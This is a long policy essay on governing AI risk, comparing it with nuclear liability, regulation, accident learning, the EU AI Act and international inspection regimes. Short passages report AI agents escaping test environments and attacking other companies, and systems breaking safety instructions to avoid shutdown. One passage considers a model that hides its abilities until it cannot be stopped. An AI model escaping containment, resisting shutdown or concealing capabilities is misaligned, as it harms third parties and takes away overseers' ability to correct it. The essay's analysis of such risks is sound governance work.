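Trout expects insurers to act partly as regulators, because they lose money when their customers have accidents. American Nuclear Insurers, the pool that provides the liability cover, sends specialist engineers to inspect plants. Nuclear owners also have their own insurance company, whose members must join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. The institute inspects plants and shares good practice. After one utility's managers ignored warnings, the institute took those warnings to the company's board and the NRC, and the chief executive and chief operating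 officer lost their jobs. Every operator had reason to support this, since each would help pay for a serious accident at another plant and suffer from the public's reaction.

*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) considers civilian nuclear energy the most direct parallel to frontier AI among the industries it examines, but acknowledges that the sources and likelihood of AI catastrophes can seem unclear. That makes AI insurance premiums hard to set. The average premium for a single-reactor nuclear site was about $1.1 million in 2025. If core damage occurred once in 10,000 years and always used up the full $500 million of coverage, the expected cost would be only $50,000 a year. The premium also has to cover smaller claims, legal costs and the insurers' uncertainty. That uncertainty is still considerable after decades of experience with reactors, and the first AI premiums would be largely guesswork.

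It would also be harder to say what the policy covers. People may dispute how badly radiation harmed them, but they usually know which reactor it came from. A criminal, by contrast, might use several AI models in one attack, including a downloaded one whose safeguards somebody had removed. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* predicts disputes over what counts as an insurable "AI incident".

Exclusive liability could make some of this worse by weakening customers' incentive to be careful. A hospital that connects a model to its drug pumps without testing it has considerable control over the risk, so it should have that incentive. Trout's rule would suit a highly autonomous system better than a tool that depends on how a customer installs it. No insurance payment could compensate for human extinction, so liability can only supplement other controls on the most extreme risks.

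### Whether strict rules held nuclear power back

Some people think nuclear regulation shows what AI regulation should avoid. Policy Exchange's *Expediting Civil Nuclear Power in the UK* blames the industry's problems partly on rules that require "costly, painstaking and extensive safety measures", which it traces to historic public fears. The Breakthrough Institute's *The NRC's Problem Isn't Caution. It's Architecture* argues that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission is structured around a single aim, safety, although the system it governs now has several. An official may take the blame for an accident, but rarely for a power station that was never built or for deaths from the coal burned in its place.

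The institute's diagnosis is persuasive, but when a regulator has several aims, they can conflict. Until 1975 the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and Congress broke it up largely because of the conflict between those roles.

Defenders of strict rules can point to other causes of the American nuclear industry's decline. Utilities' orders for new reactors had collapsed by the late 1970s, before Three Mile Island, as electricity demand grew more slowly and borrowing became more expensive. By late 2008, companies had announced up to 30 new reactors, but the Congressional Research Service reports that falling gas prices and uncertainty over carbon rules put most of them on hold. Of the 13 American reactors that closed between 2013 and April 2022, seven couldn't compete in their electricity markets, three needed expensive repairs, and three retired under agreements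 with state utility regulators.

Even given these figures, complying with the safety rules is part of the reason nuclear power costs more than gas. But the rules can't be the whole explanation. Projects in Georgia and South Carolina used the same reactor design under the same federal regulator. Both ran far over budget, but the developers in Georgia finished their two reactors in 2024, while those in South Carolina abandoned theirs in 2017.

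Accidents have also held the nuclear industry back. After Fukushima, governments slowed their plans for new reactors, especially in Japan and Western Europe. Rules that prevent a disaster may therefore help an industry grow.

A 2024 US law called for more efficient nuclear licensing, and the NRC issued new and proposed rules for advanced reactors after President Trump's executive orders of May 2025. These changes roughly test how much regulation contributes to the high cost of nuclear power. If costs stay high despite quicker reviews, regulation will look less important as a cause. Guerra and Khlaaf, writing for the AI Now Institute, warn that weakening regulators' independence could lead officials to accept more radiation risk for the public. The benefits of looser rules would probably appear within years, but a higher risk of a rare accident could go unnoticed for decades.

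Opponents of strict AI rules similarly worry that the rules would delay or block useful products, such as a medical system that arrives two years late. They also fear that only the largest companies could afford the paperwork, or that development would move to countries with weaker rules. Supporters can limit this damage by requiring licenses only for frontier models, much as New York's revenue threshold already exempts small firms. They can also argue that an AI disaster would probably bring harsher, more hurried rules than any legislature would write today.

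The comparison with nuclear power probably understates how much delay would hurt AI companies. A two-year review is a modest part of the life of a reactor, which takes many years to build and may run for 60. An AI company would probably have replaced its model before such a review ended.

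## Regulation that changes as evidence arrives

A legislature that regulates AI early may write rules for models that companies have replaced by the time the rules apply. If it waits until the danger is clear, the harm may already have happened. Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé (2026), in *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?*, call this the evidence dilemma.

### The cost of acting and the cost of waiting

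A small model with invented numbers shows how the choice works. Suppose a government thinks there is a probability p that a new technology is dangerous. Regulating now would cost C, mostly in lost benefits and paperwork, and would prevent the harm. If the government waits, it will find out whether the danger is real. If the technology turns out to be safe, waiting costs nothing. If it is dangerous, there is a probability q that the evidence comes too late and society suffers harm H. Otherwise the government regulates in time and pays C then. The expected cost of waiting is:

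p × [qH + (1 − q)C]

Let C be 2, H be 100 and p be 0.1. If q is 0.3, waiting costs 0.1 × (30 + 1.4), or 3.14. Acting now costs only 2, so the government should act now. If q is 0.1, waiting costs 1.18, so the government should wait. Waiting is the better choice whenever q is below about 0.18. Two officials who agree on how dangerous a technology is can therefore differ on whether to regulate it now, because one expects the evidence to arrive sooner.

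The model assumes that an early rule works perfectly, although its drafters know the least about the technology. If the rule prevented only 60% of the harm, acting now would cost 2 plus another 4 in expected harm, which is worse than waiting in either case. The model also assumes that late regulation costs no more than early regulation, which Collingridge would have disputed. If it cost five times as much, waiting with q at 0.1 would cost 1.9 and lose almost all its advantage. The model also ignores who bears the costs. Companies and their customers pay most of C, while H could fall on anyone.

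For AI, p is hard to estimate because there is little history to learn from and models keep changing. Régis and colleagues add that a model's behaviour in tests doesn't always predict its behaviour in use. Researchers may know that a model can help with certain hacking tasks but not how many more attacks an economy will suffer.

The value of q depends on how fast the technology develops compared with how fast the government acts. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in 2021, and most of the Act applied from August 2026. If a danger took two years to go from first evidence to serious harm, a law on that timetable would take effect about three years too late.

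H may be the easiest of the three to study. Carpenter (2026) notes in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* that the US government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and proposes the same exercise for the most severe AI risks. An insurer can estimate the damage from a week-long power cut without knowing who might cause it. From that estimate, a government would learn how much it stands to lose, but not how likely the loss is or how much warning it would get.

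### Rules that are easier to change

Governments face a less stark choice if early rules are temporary. Suppose half of C falls before the evidence arrives and half after it, and the government repeals the rule if the danger turns out not to be real. Even when q is 0.1, the expected cost of acting now is then 1 plus a 10% chance of another 1, or 1.1, which is less than the expected cost of waiting.

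The saving depends on the government repealing unnecessary rules. If it does so only half the time, the expected cost rises to 1.55. An expiry date helps because the rule ends unless legislators vote to keep it, though they often do. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act on nuclear liability in 1957 as a ten-year measure and has renewed it repeatedly, most recently until the end of 2065. An expiry date can also end a rule that society still needs if legislators are deadlocked when the date arrives. For a danger with a very large H, a scheduled review is safer because the rule stays in force during the review.

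Lawmakers can also keep a law current by specifying a result and letting companies choose the method. The AI Act, for example, requires high-risk systems to be accurate and robust to an appropriate level. Technical codes define "appropriate", and experts can revise a code faster than a parliament can amend a law. But companies need the code to comply, so the law is hard to apply until the code exists.

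The OECD blog post *How anticipatory governance can lead to AI policies* argues that regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised trials under adjusted rules, can also show regulators where they need to adapt next.

### The EU AI Act in December 2026

The AI Act uses almost all of these tools. It regulates most AI systems according to their use, with the heaviest duties on "high-risk" ones. The European Commission's guide to the law, *AI Act*, gives examples such as software that sorts job applications, scores exams or decides who gets a loan. Separate rules cover general-purpose models, including those behind chatbots.

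In mid-2026 the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed several deadlines. The table follows the timetable in *AI Act* (2025), a briefing by the European Parliament's research service, updated in October 2026.

| Applies from | Rules | Original date |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Eight bans, including social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools | Unchanged |
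| August 2025 | Duties on providers of general-purpose models | Unchanged |
| August 2026 | Most other rules; enforcement begins | Unchanged |
| 2 December 2026 | A ninth ban, on AI that generates child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent | None; added in 2026 |
| 2 December 2026 | Transparency duties for some content-generating systems that were on the market before August 2026 | August 2026 |
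| August 2027 | Every member state should have a sandbox running | August 2026 |
| December 2027 | High-risk rules for uses such as hiring and credit scoring | August 2026 |
| August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products, such as surgical robots | August 2027 |

In December 2026, the developer of a frontier model has legal duties under the Act, but the maker of a CV-sorting program will not face the high-risk rules for another year. This order is strange if the timetable is supposed to follow the evidence, because bias in hiring software is one of the better-documented harms from AI, while the dangers of frontier models are among the most uncertain.

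The delay happened because the technical standards for high-risk systems were late. In May 2023 the Commission asked Europe's standards bodies to write these standards, and a company that follows them is presumed to comply with the law. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management, and were still working on the rest. The Commission hasn't yet requested standards for general-purpose models. It points companies to a code of practice instead, but following the code doesn't give them the same legal presumption.

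Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, complains that the changes are "more cosmetic than real" and that the EU has only given itself more time. She thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and moving a deadline leaves those demands in place. Companies may also learn from the postponement to wait, since those that prepared for August 2026 spent money earlier than they needed to. But the Omnibus also simplified the obligations of smaller organisations, according to ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation*, an overview from a European research project. The new ban shows that legislators can add a rule within a few years when the harm is visible and few people defend the product.

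Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) argue in *The Stories We Govern By* that the Act's categories assume officials can identify risks in advance and that those risks will stay the same in every setting. A system the Act treats as low-risk could still do serious harm if people use it in an unexpected way. Oldenburg and Papyshev would rather have regulators monitor systems in use and reclassify them as results come in.

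The Act is less rigid than this suggests. As passed in 2024, it requires the Commission to review the lists of banned and high-risk uses every year. The Commission can add high-risk uses without a new law, though only within areas the Act already covers, such as employment and education. It can also change the computation threshold, currently 10²⁵ operations, above which the law presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk. The critics make a stronger case that the law does little after something goes wrong. They cite research that found compensation in only a few AI incidents, usually under older laws such as copyright.

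### What sandboxes have shown

Most of the evidence on sandboxes comes from finance. Britain's financial regulator opened one in 2016, and economists at the Bank for International Settlements later found that companies raised about 15% more capital after joining. Investors apparently took admission as a good sign. The extra capital is useful to a start-up, but it doesn't show that customers were safer or that the regulator wrote better rules.

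There is much less evidence for AI. Spain chose twelve high-risk systems for a trial sandbox in 2025, partly to produce practical guides for other companies. The volunteers can reveal which requirements are confusing, but they are unlikely to include the companies most tempted to cut corners, and the trial can't show how a product behaves once millions of people use it. EU countries now have until August 2027 to set up their sandboxes, so many will have had little time to learn from them before the first high-risk rules apply that December.

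Sandboxes suit products whose failures stay small during the trial. A bank can let 500 customers try an AI loan adviser and compensate them if it gives bad advice. Testing a frontier model can itself be dangerous, as OpenAI found in July 2026 when its models broke out of a test environment and attacked other companies. A regulator would have to check that a sandbox could contain such a model before using it to gather evidence.

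### Resilience as an alternative

A government can also prepare for harm without knowing how likely it is. The *Short Guide to Managing AI Risks for Policymakers* (2026) takes this approach. Three researchers developed it with support from Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal. According to Régis and colleagues, the guide advises policymakers to reduce society's vulnerabilities, limit how far harm can spread, and stay able to adapt as they learn more.

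In the model above, fewer vulnerabilities and less spread would lower H, and a government that could adapt quickly would lower q. If better defences cut H from 100 to 50, waiting with q at 0.3 would cost 1.64 instead of 3.14. Waiting would then be better than acting now, provided the defences cost less than 0.36. The defences would also help if the harm had a different source, since a hospital that can work for a week without its computers is ready for a flood as well as a cyberattack.

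Régis and colleagues think policymakers can learn much of this from other fields. AI Frontiers' *AI Risk Management Can Learn a Lot From Other Industries* suggests learning from fields where risks change quickly, such as financial markets. Nuclear technology changes slowly, while a new AI model can make earlier risk calculations obsolete within months.

Financial regulators use versions of all three measures. They make banks hold capital that can absorb losses, which makes the banks less vulnerable. American stock exchanges stop trading for 15 minutes if a leading share index falls 7% in a day, to keep panic from spreading. Regulators regularly test large banks against an imagined recession and can change the scenario as new dangers appear. An equivalent test for AI might require a power company to show once a year that it could run the grid after switching off its AI systems.

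Before the 2008 financial crisis, many banks looked safe individually but had invested in similar mortgages, so they got into trouble together. AI may create the same problem. *AI Resilience* (2026), by the University of St.Gallen and Zurich Insurance Group, describes a report which found that seemingly independent AI systems can share underlying weaknesses, so a failure could spread across whole industries. For example, a hospital gains little by buying a backup system from a second supplier if both products run on the same model.

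Meanwhile, dependence on AI is growing. The share of firms using AI rose from 8.7% in 2023 to 20.2% in 2025, according to OECD figures cited by Régis and colleagues. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn in *Load-Bearing* that operators of critical infrastructure in the United States are adopting AI faster than anyone can safeguard against the risks. Once a utility has retrained or dismissed the staff who used to do the work, switching the AI off becomes much harder. A requirement to keep manual backups is therefore easiest to meet if it comes early.

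### Kapoor and Narayanan's case

The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan go further and argue that governments should mostly prefer resilience to restrictions on AI companies. They recommended it as the main approach to catastrophic risks in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, and defend it at length in a later essay for the institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*

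Kapoor and Narayanan start with how much effort restrictions take. Preventing the spread of nuclear weapons has required a treaty, an inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force. This has worked to some degree because bombs need enriched uranium, which is hard to get. They see no equivalent bottleneck for AI. They estimate that publicly available models are at most a few months behind the best ones, so controls could delay the spread of dangerous abilities by only months. To delay it longer, governments would have to restrict downloadable models, then access to commercial ones, and perhaps the movement of researchers. If somebody then found a much cheaper way to train models, the controls would fail all at once.

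Kapoor and Narayanan prefer to put defences at the many points where an attacker could be stopped. Someone planning a biological attack still needs materials, equipment and practical skill, so governments can screen DNA orders and track dangerous supplies whether or not AI gave the instructions. In computer security, automated tools have for years found flaws on a scale that people can't match. Anyone could download these tools, and defenders used them to fix their own software. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that earlier transitions were painful, including a period when 15-year-olds could take down major websites.

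The argument about months is strong for abilities that will soon spread anyway, but weaker as a case against early controls, because a few months can be very useful to a prepared defender. Kapoor and Narayanan accept this for pre-release tests, which they consider a fairly mild intervention, but they underrate scarce chips as a physical bottleneck. Older security tools mostly needed a skilled person to turn a flaw into an attack. OpenAI's Astra could do much of that work itself, while a small hospital may still take weeks to install a patch.

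Resilience also needs money and effort from thousands of schools, hospitals and local governments, whereas restrictions fall on a few rich companies. Kapoor and Narayanan suspect that this is why governments have neglected resilience, and concede that the US government is not known for coordinating such efforts well. The advice is nevertheless widely shared. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also calls for stronger infrastructure and for institutions able to respond to new threats, according to the IISD's summary, *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*.

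### How nuclear rules changed after accidents

Resilience and adaptable rules both depend on learning from failures. In *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, Bhardwaj thinks AI companies could learn a lot from the nuclear industry, which has revised its practices after each major accident. But the nuclear industry has also missed chances to learn with less harm.

In September 1977, a valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling, but the reactor was running at low power and they recovered before it was damaged. An engineer at the manufacturer warned colleagues in writing that operators needed new instructions, but the company had not sent any by March 1979, when almost the same sequence caused the accident at Three Mile Island.

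The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, then held back new operating licences for about a year. It required better training for operators, clearer control rooms and detailed plans for evacuating nearby residents, and placed more of its own inspectors at plants. These changes dealt directly with what had gone wrong and applied to existing reactors too.

After the Fukushima accident in 2011, an NRC task force reported within about four months. In March 2012 the agency ordered operators to prepare for a long loss of power, whatever caused it. The operators bought portable pumps and generators, stored them at their plants and set up two national depots that could send more within 24 hours. This is close to what the Mila guide recommends, because a portable pump is useful after a flood, an earthquake or a disaster nobody thought of.

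The formal rule took much longer. The NRC's commissioners approved it in January 2019 by three votes to two, after removing a requirement that every plant's emergency plans cope with the latest estimates of floods and earthquakes. The majority preferred to handle those hazards plant by plant. Japan replaced its regulator and made existing reactors meet stricter standards before they could restart, while Germany decided to close its reactors. The three governments responded differently to the same accident, so evidence alone didn't determine the rules.

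An AI rule that took eight years would arrive after many generations of models. But when a model runs on an AI company's own computers, the company can correct it for every customer within hours, whereas no utility could refit a fleet of reactors that quickly. The company loses this advantage once it publishes the model's weights.

Governments can also plan their response to an accident before it happens. Chatham House, a think tank in London, argues that crises rarely produce new forms of governance and more often activate ones that already exist. It recommends "off-the-shelf" agreements so that leaders don't have to negotiate from scratch. A parliament could similarly draft emergency powers over AI, with an expiry date, and debate them before a crisis, when people are calmer.

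### Failures that allow no second attempt

Some people think learning from accidents is the wrong model for the most advanced AI. According to Oldenburg and Papyshev's summary, *The Problem*, a 2025 statement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, says AI is approaching an "irreversible threshold" beyond which people could no longer control it. The institute wants an international "off switch" ready before then. *Preparing for the AI Crisis*, by the campaign group AIGS Canada, makes the milder argument that governments must start preparing now because "there won't be a second chance to prepare".

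Changing regulation as evidence arrives works when people can recover from the failures that supply the evidence. Three Mile Island and Fukushima led to safer reactors because regulators were still there to write new rules. If the first serious loss of control over an AI system were permanent, nobody could use it to improve the next system. The pilots and monitoring that Oldenburg and Papyshev recommend work well for biased hiring software, but they would give no protection against a permanent loss of control.

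But a government can't decide what to do just from knowing that one possible harm is very large. Suppose H in the model were 10,000 and q were 0.3. Acting now would be worthwhile only if p were above about one in 1,500. Nobody has a method for distinguishing a chance of one in 1,000 from one in 100,000 for an event that has never happened. People will therefore find the case for early limits overwhelming or unconvincing depending on whether they consider loss of control plausible or fanciful.

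Much of the disagreement is about how fast AI will progress. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project's reply to Kapoor and Narayanan, predicts that AI will begin improving itself within two to ten years and will eventually be able to do things that others now rule out. If that is right, warnings from today's systems could be out of date before regulators have acted on them. If progress is slower, there will be more small failures to learn from and more time to fix their causes.

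Régis and colleagues refer to several recent incidents in which agents from Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and Google escaped their testing environments. These resemble the near miss at Davis-Besse more than the accident at Three Mile Island, and they give regulators a chance to act before a disaster. A law could require every frontier developer to check for the same fault within days of such an escape, and to show that it had fixed the fault before starting another large training run. This would not satisfy someone who expects the first dangerous system to hide its abilities until it can no longer be stopped. Guarding against that danger would require safeguards before training begins, based on an argument that no accident has yet confirmed.

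## International control and shared assessment

A law like this would bind only the developers that one country can reach. Developers elsewhere could carry on as before, and their agents could attack computers anywhere in the world. Solar geo-engineering raises the same problem, because particles that one government releases would change its neighbours' climate too.

To manage such risks together, governments have to agree on the facts, set limits, and check that everyone keeps to them. Different organisations usually do these jobs. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) assesses facts but can't limit anyone's emissions. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks whether countries keep to nuclear limits they accepted in a treaty.

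### How the climate panel works

The World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme set up the IPCC in 1988, and 195 governments now belong to it. It assesses published research and does none of its own. Governments nominate scientists, and an elected bureau selects authors to write the assessments. Outside experts comment on a first draft, then experts and governments comment on a second. The 234 authors of the 2021 volume on the physical climate cited more than 14,000 works and dealt with about 78,000 comments.

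Government delegates then approve the summary line by line, by consensus. The authors attend and can refuse wording that the full report doesn't support. A government can therefore weaken an inconvenient sentence but should not be able to insert a false one. Its negotiators can hardly dispute a finding later if its own delegates approved it.

A full round of reports takes five to seven years, which suits climate change better than AI. A seven-year round that ended in 2026 would have begun in 2019, when the best language models struggled to write a coherent page.

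Agreement on facts doesn't guarantee action either. The IPCC's first report, in 1990, helped bring about a UN climate treaty two years later, but yearly carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels have since risen by more than half. The Millennium Project, the network of futures researchers, overstates the failure when it objects that the IPCC approach "has not led to a governance system for climate change". The Paris Agreement of 2015 requires governments to set targets and report on them, although each government chooses its own target.

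### Two failed requests for an assessment of geo-engineering

In March 2019 Switzerland and several other countries asked the UN Environment Assembly, where every UN member has a seat, to commission an assessment of geo-engineering. The assessment would have covered the science, the risks, the people doing the work and the options for governing it, but would not have restricted anyone's activities. Delegates disagreed over how much to emphasize precaution and whether one assessment should cover both reflecting sunlight and removing carbon dioxide from the air. The United States and Saudi Arabia led the opposition, and Switzerland withdrew the request.

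Switzerland tried again in 2024 with a draft on solar geo-engineering alone. The draft first proposed a group of experts, but this was reduced to a central collection of information. African governments wanted the text to commit countries to non-use, building on the 2010 biodiversity decision. The United States and others would not accept that, and Switzerland withdrew this draft too.

Both sides treated a request for facts about geo-engineering as the start of an argument about rules. Opponents feared that an official expert group would make the technology look respectable, while governments that wanted to keep the option open feared that an assessment would lead to restrictions. Climate scientists had an easier start because governments set up the IPCC before any treaty limited emissions, and those governments kept a say over its summaries.

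### Scientific panels for AI

Governments at the first AI safety summit, held in Britain in November 2023, commissioned what became the International AI Safety Report. Most UN members had no part in commissioning it. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the report. According to Bengio's *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, more than 70 experts contributed to the interim edition of 2024, including 32 nominated by the participating countries. The governments asked for no policy recommendations. Full editions followed in January 2025 and February 2026, several times as often as the IPCC publishes its full assessments.

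The UN General Assembly created a panel with a wider mandate in August 2025. It appointed the 40 members early the next year after the United States requested a recorded vote, the United Nations reported in *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*. Members serve as individuals and don't represent their governments. Two come from the United States and two from China. They first met in March 2026 and published a preliminary report on 1 July.

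The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) concluded that people lack reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous AI. The panel found no scientific guarantee that AI agents will follow instructions, and cited laboratory tests in which systems broke safety instructions to avoid being shut down. It also reported that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China 15%. Most countries, including many rich ones, can't assess the most capable models for themselves.

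In *Artificial General Intelligence*, a set of slides from May, Glenn (2026) quotes Bengio, who also co-chairs the UN panel, as predicting that the report would mention deception by AI systems but leave out the loss of control that could follow. Members from industry and some academics were resisting what they considered hypothetical. The published summary does discuss control, so either Bengio was too pessimistic or some members changed their minds.

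No government had to approve the text, which is partly why the panel could finish it in four months, but a government that dislikes a finding can say it never accepted it. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke, a former UN negotiator for developing countries, argues that such panels lose their authority unless they balance scientific credibility with political legitimacy. The AI panel has so far put credibility first. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the panel's co-chairs also declined to recommend policies because they thought doing so would politicise the evidence.

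### The UN dialogue

The same resolution created a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), an analysis by three legal scholars, puts attendance at more than 4,200 people from nearly 170 states. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports just over 3,000 participants and 163 national delegations. By either count, far more countries took part than in the earlier summits.

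Tanner and colleagues report that in the consultations beforehand, governments ranked building up their own AI capacity first, while most other groups ranked safety first. Australia, Uruguay and the EU called for AI that respects human rights law, but the joint statement by the Group of 77 developing countries and China didn't mention human rights. The legal scholars found very little in the statements about where governments could discuss AI as a threat to peace. They thought wider access to the technology was the most likely subject for real commitments.

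The co-chairs' summary came out in September. According to the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, the co-chairs saw agreement emerging on AI's promise for development, the divide between countries, the protection of human rights and children, and the need to cooperate. A government could support all of these points without changing what its AI companies do.

By December 2026 the two UN bodies had published a preliminary report and the first short thematic briefs, held a two-day meeting and issued a summary of it. They had not set limits on AI, which was outside their remit. The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) sets out the next steps. The second dialogue will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, and its co-chairs, from South Korea and Saint Kitts and Nevis, must also lead talks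 on "common understandings" about priorities for international governance. The results will feed into a UN review of digital policy that September. The panel's mandate runs for three years, but the General Assembly has so far authorised only this one further dialogue.

### The Baruch Plan

Governments tried to control atomic energy soon after its discovery. In January 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, the UN General Assembly used its first resolution to set up a commission on the subject.

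An American group that included Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the laboratory that built the bomb, wrote the Acheson–Lilienthal report. The group doubted that inspection alone would work, because if countries ran their own enrichment plants, inspectors would have to guess what each government meant to do with them. It wanted an international authority to own the uranium mines and run all the dangerous plants. Any such plant run by a country would then be a violation, whatever that country intended.

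Bernard Baruch, a financier, presented a tougher version of the American plan to the UN in June 1946. Countries that broke the rules would face punishment, and no permanent member of the Security Council could veto it. The United States would give up its bombs only once the control system was working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that countries ban and destroy the bombs first and settle the controls afterward.

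Neither government trusted the other enough to go first. The Soviet Union had few allies in the UN and refused to give up its veto. It also had a secret bomb project that inspectors might have found. The United States tested two atomic bombs in the Pacific that July, during the talks. At the end of the year the commission approved the American plan ten to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan stalled in the Security Council. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

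Excessive secrecy and American domestic politics were also causes, according to work that Hatz reviews. The dispute over the order of steps seems the most instructive cause for AI. A country in the lead wants to see controls working before it gives up its advantage, while a country that is behind wants that advantage gone before it accepts controls.

### The IAEA and the treaty bargain

In December 1953 President Eisenhower proposed a more modest plan, in which countries with nuclear technology would share it for peaceful purposes through an international agency, which would check that nobody used the help to make weapons. That agency, the IAEA, opened in Vienna in 1957. At first it inspected only particular reactors and materials, mostly ones that a supplier had sold on condition of inspection.

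Britain, France and China had also tested bombs by the end of 1964. President Kennedy had warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968, was a bargain meant to prevent this. Countries without nuclear weapons promised never to acquire them and accepted inspection of all their nuclear material. In return, they kept the right to peaceful nuclear technology, and the five countries that already had the bomb promised to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

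Almost every country joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. India, Israel and Pakistan never did, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. Nine countries now have nuclear weapons, far fewer than Kennedy feared. This is partly because of the treaty and partly because the United States promised to defend allies such as West Germany and Japan.

The five nuclear powers have kept their side of the bargain less well. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026, three years after Russia suspended its participation (Atlantic Council, 2026). The Quincy Institute argues that efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons stall without leadership from the United States, Russia and China.

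### How nuclear inspections work

Safeguards, the IAEA's system of accounting and inspection, resemble a stock check. A country declares its nuclear material and describes the plants that hold it. Each plant keeps accounts, and inspectors calculate:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

The difference between the nuclear material a facility has on record and the amount it actually holds should be close to zero. Inspectors weigh containers, take samples and count fuel assemblies to check the records. Between visits, cameras monitor the site and seals show whether anyone has opened a container. The IAEA tries to detect the loss of a "significant quantity", which is roughly enough for a first bomb: 8 kilograms of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235.

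Small percentage errors in measurement become serious at a large plant. A plant that separates 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year from used fuel, and measures it to within 1%, could be wrong by 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. Inspectors at such plants have to rely heavily on cameras, seals and their own presence on site.

Accounting also can't find material that a country never declared. Iraq belonged to the NPT and let inspectors into its declared sites, but after the 1991 Gulf War they discovered that it had been secretly trying to enrich uranium for a bomb. In 1997 the IAEA introduced an additional, optional agreement that gives inspectors more information, access to more places and the right to take dust samples, which can carry traces of secret nuclear work.

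Finding a violation is easier than stopping it. In 1992, IAEA samples showed that North Korea had separated plutonium more often than it had admitted. The agency referred the case to the Security Council the following year, but North Korea still tested a nuclear bomb in 2006.

### An IAEA for AI

In 2023 Sam Altman and two colleagues at OpenAI proposed an international authority that could inspect AI projects above a set level of capability or compute, test them and restrict their use. Most of the detailed versions of this idea treat advanced chips as the equivalent of uranium. "Chips for Peace", a 2024 proposal that Hatz reviews, copies the NPT's bargain. Member countries would regulate their own frontier developers, share the benefits of AI widely, and restrict chip supplies to countries that don't join.

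The comparison between AI and nuclear technology holds best for supply. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the finest patterns on leading chips, and TSMC in Taiwan makes most of those chips. Few stages of the nuclear industry are as concentrated. Chips also go out of date within several years, so a country that lost its supply would fall behind, whereas stolen plutonium stays usable for thousands of years.

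Very large training projects are fairly easy to see. A site with 100,000 chips needs about 140 megawatts of electricity, enough for more than 100,000 American homes. But a developer can cross a legal threshold, such as the EU's 10²⁵ operations, with far fewer chips. An Nvidia H100, released in 2022, performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in practice, so about 3,200 of them would reach the threshold in 90 days. They would need less than five megawatts and fit in an ordinary data centre.

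The number of chips needed to train a given model also keeps falling. If better methods halved the necessary compute every year, a developer could train an equally capable model with about 400 chips three years later. By contrast, physics sets a minimum amount of uranium for a bomb. Each time an AI inspectorate lowered its threshold to keep up, it would have more companies and universities to inspect.

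Chips have far more ordinary uses than highly enriched uranium, so finding a large stock of them proves little. Inspectors would need to know what the chips were doing. In 2023 Yonadav Shavit, then at Harvard, proposed that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the weights they were training, so that inspectors could later check a random sample of chips. If a forbidden project had used 1% of a country's chips, a sample of 300 would have a 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%, chance of including at least one of them. The test is efficient, but like nuclear accounting it covers only what the country has declared.

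An inspectorate looking for undeclared chips would first have to know where chips go after the factory sells them. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a campaign group, wants the United States to require location verification, which a chip could provide by answering a signal from a trusted server. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers within ten milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server. Location verification would help track future chips, but not the millions already in use.

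The comparison is weakest once training has finished. Stealing a bomb's worth of uranium leaves a gap in the accounts, but copying a model's weights leaves the original in place. Running the copy takes far fewer chips than training did. Chip controls can therefore do little more than delay the development of a dangerous model and limit how many people run it at scale.

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, tightening the rules at some points and loosening them at others. *From nuclear stability to AI safety* (Jones, 2025) compares export controls on AI with the Nuclear Suppliers Group, an informal club of exporters that agree on common conditions for selling nuclear technology. The nuclear suppliers are mostly enforcing a treaty that their customers have also joined, but China has joined no treaty that limits its AI. It therefore has good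 reason to see chip controls as an attempt to hold it back, and to build its own chip industry.

### The Millennium Project's study of AGI governance

The Millennium Project used foresight to study the problem. *Future AI* (2026) describes its three-part study, which was released in August 2026. Researchers first put 22 questions to 55 AI leaders from the United States, China, Britain, the EU, Canada and Russia. They used the answers to design a larger survey, and five authors then wrote scenarios of how the governance of AGI might turn out by 2035, from failure to success. The Dubai Future Foundation and the Future of Life Institute paid for the interviews.

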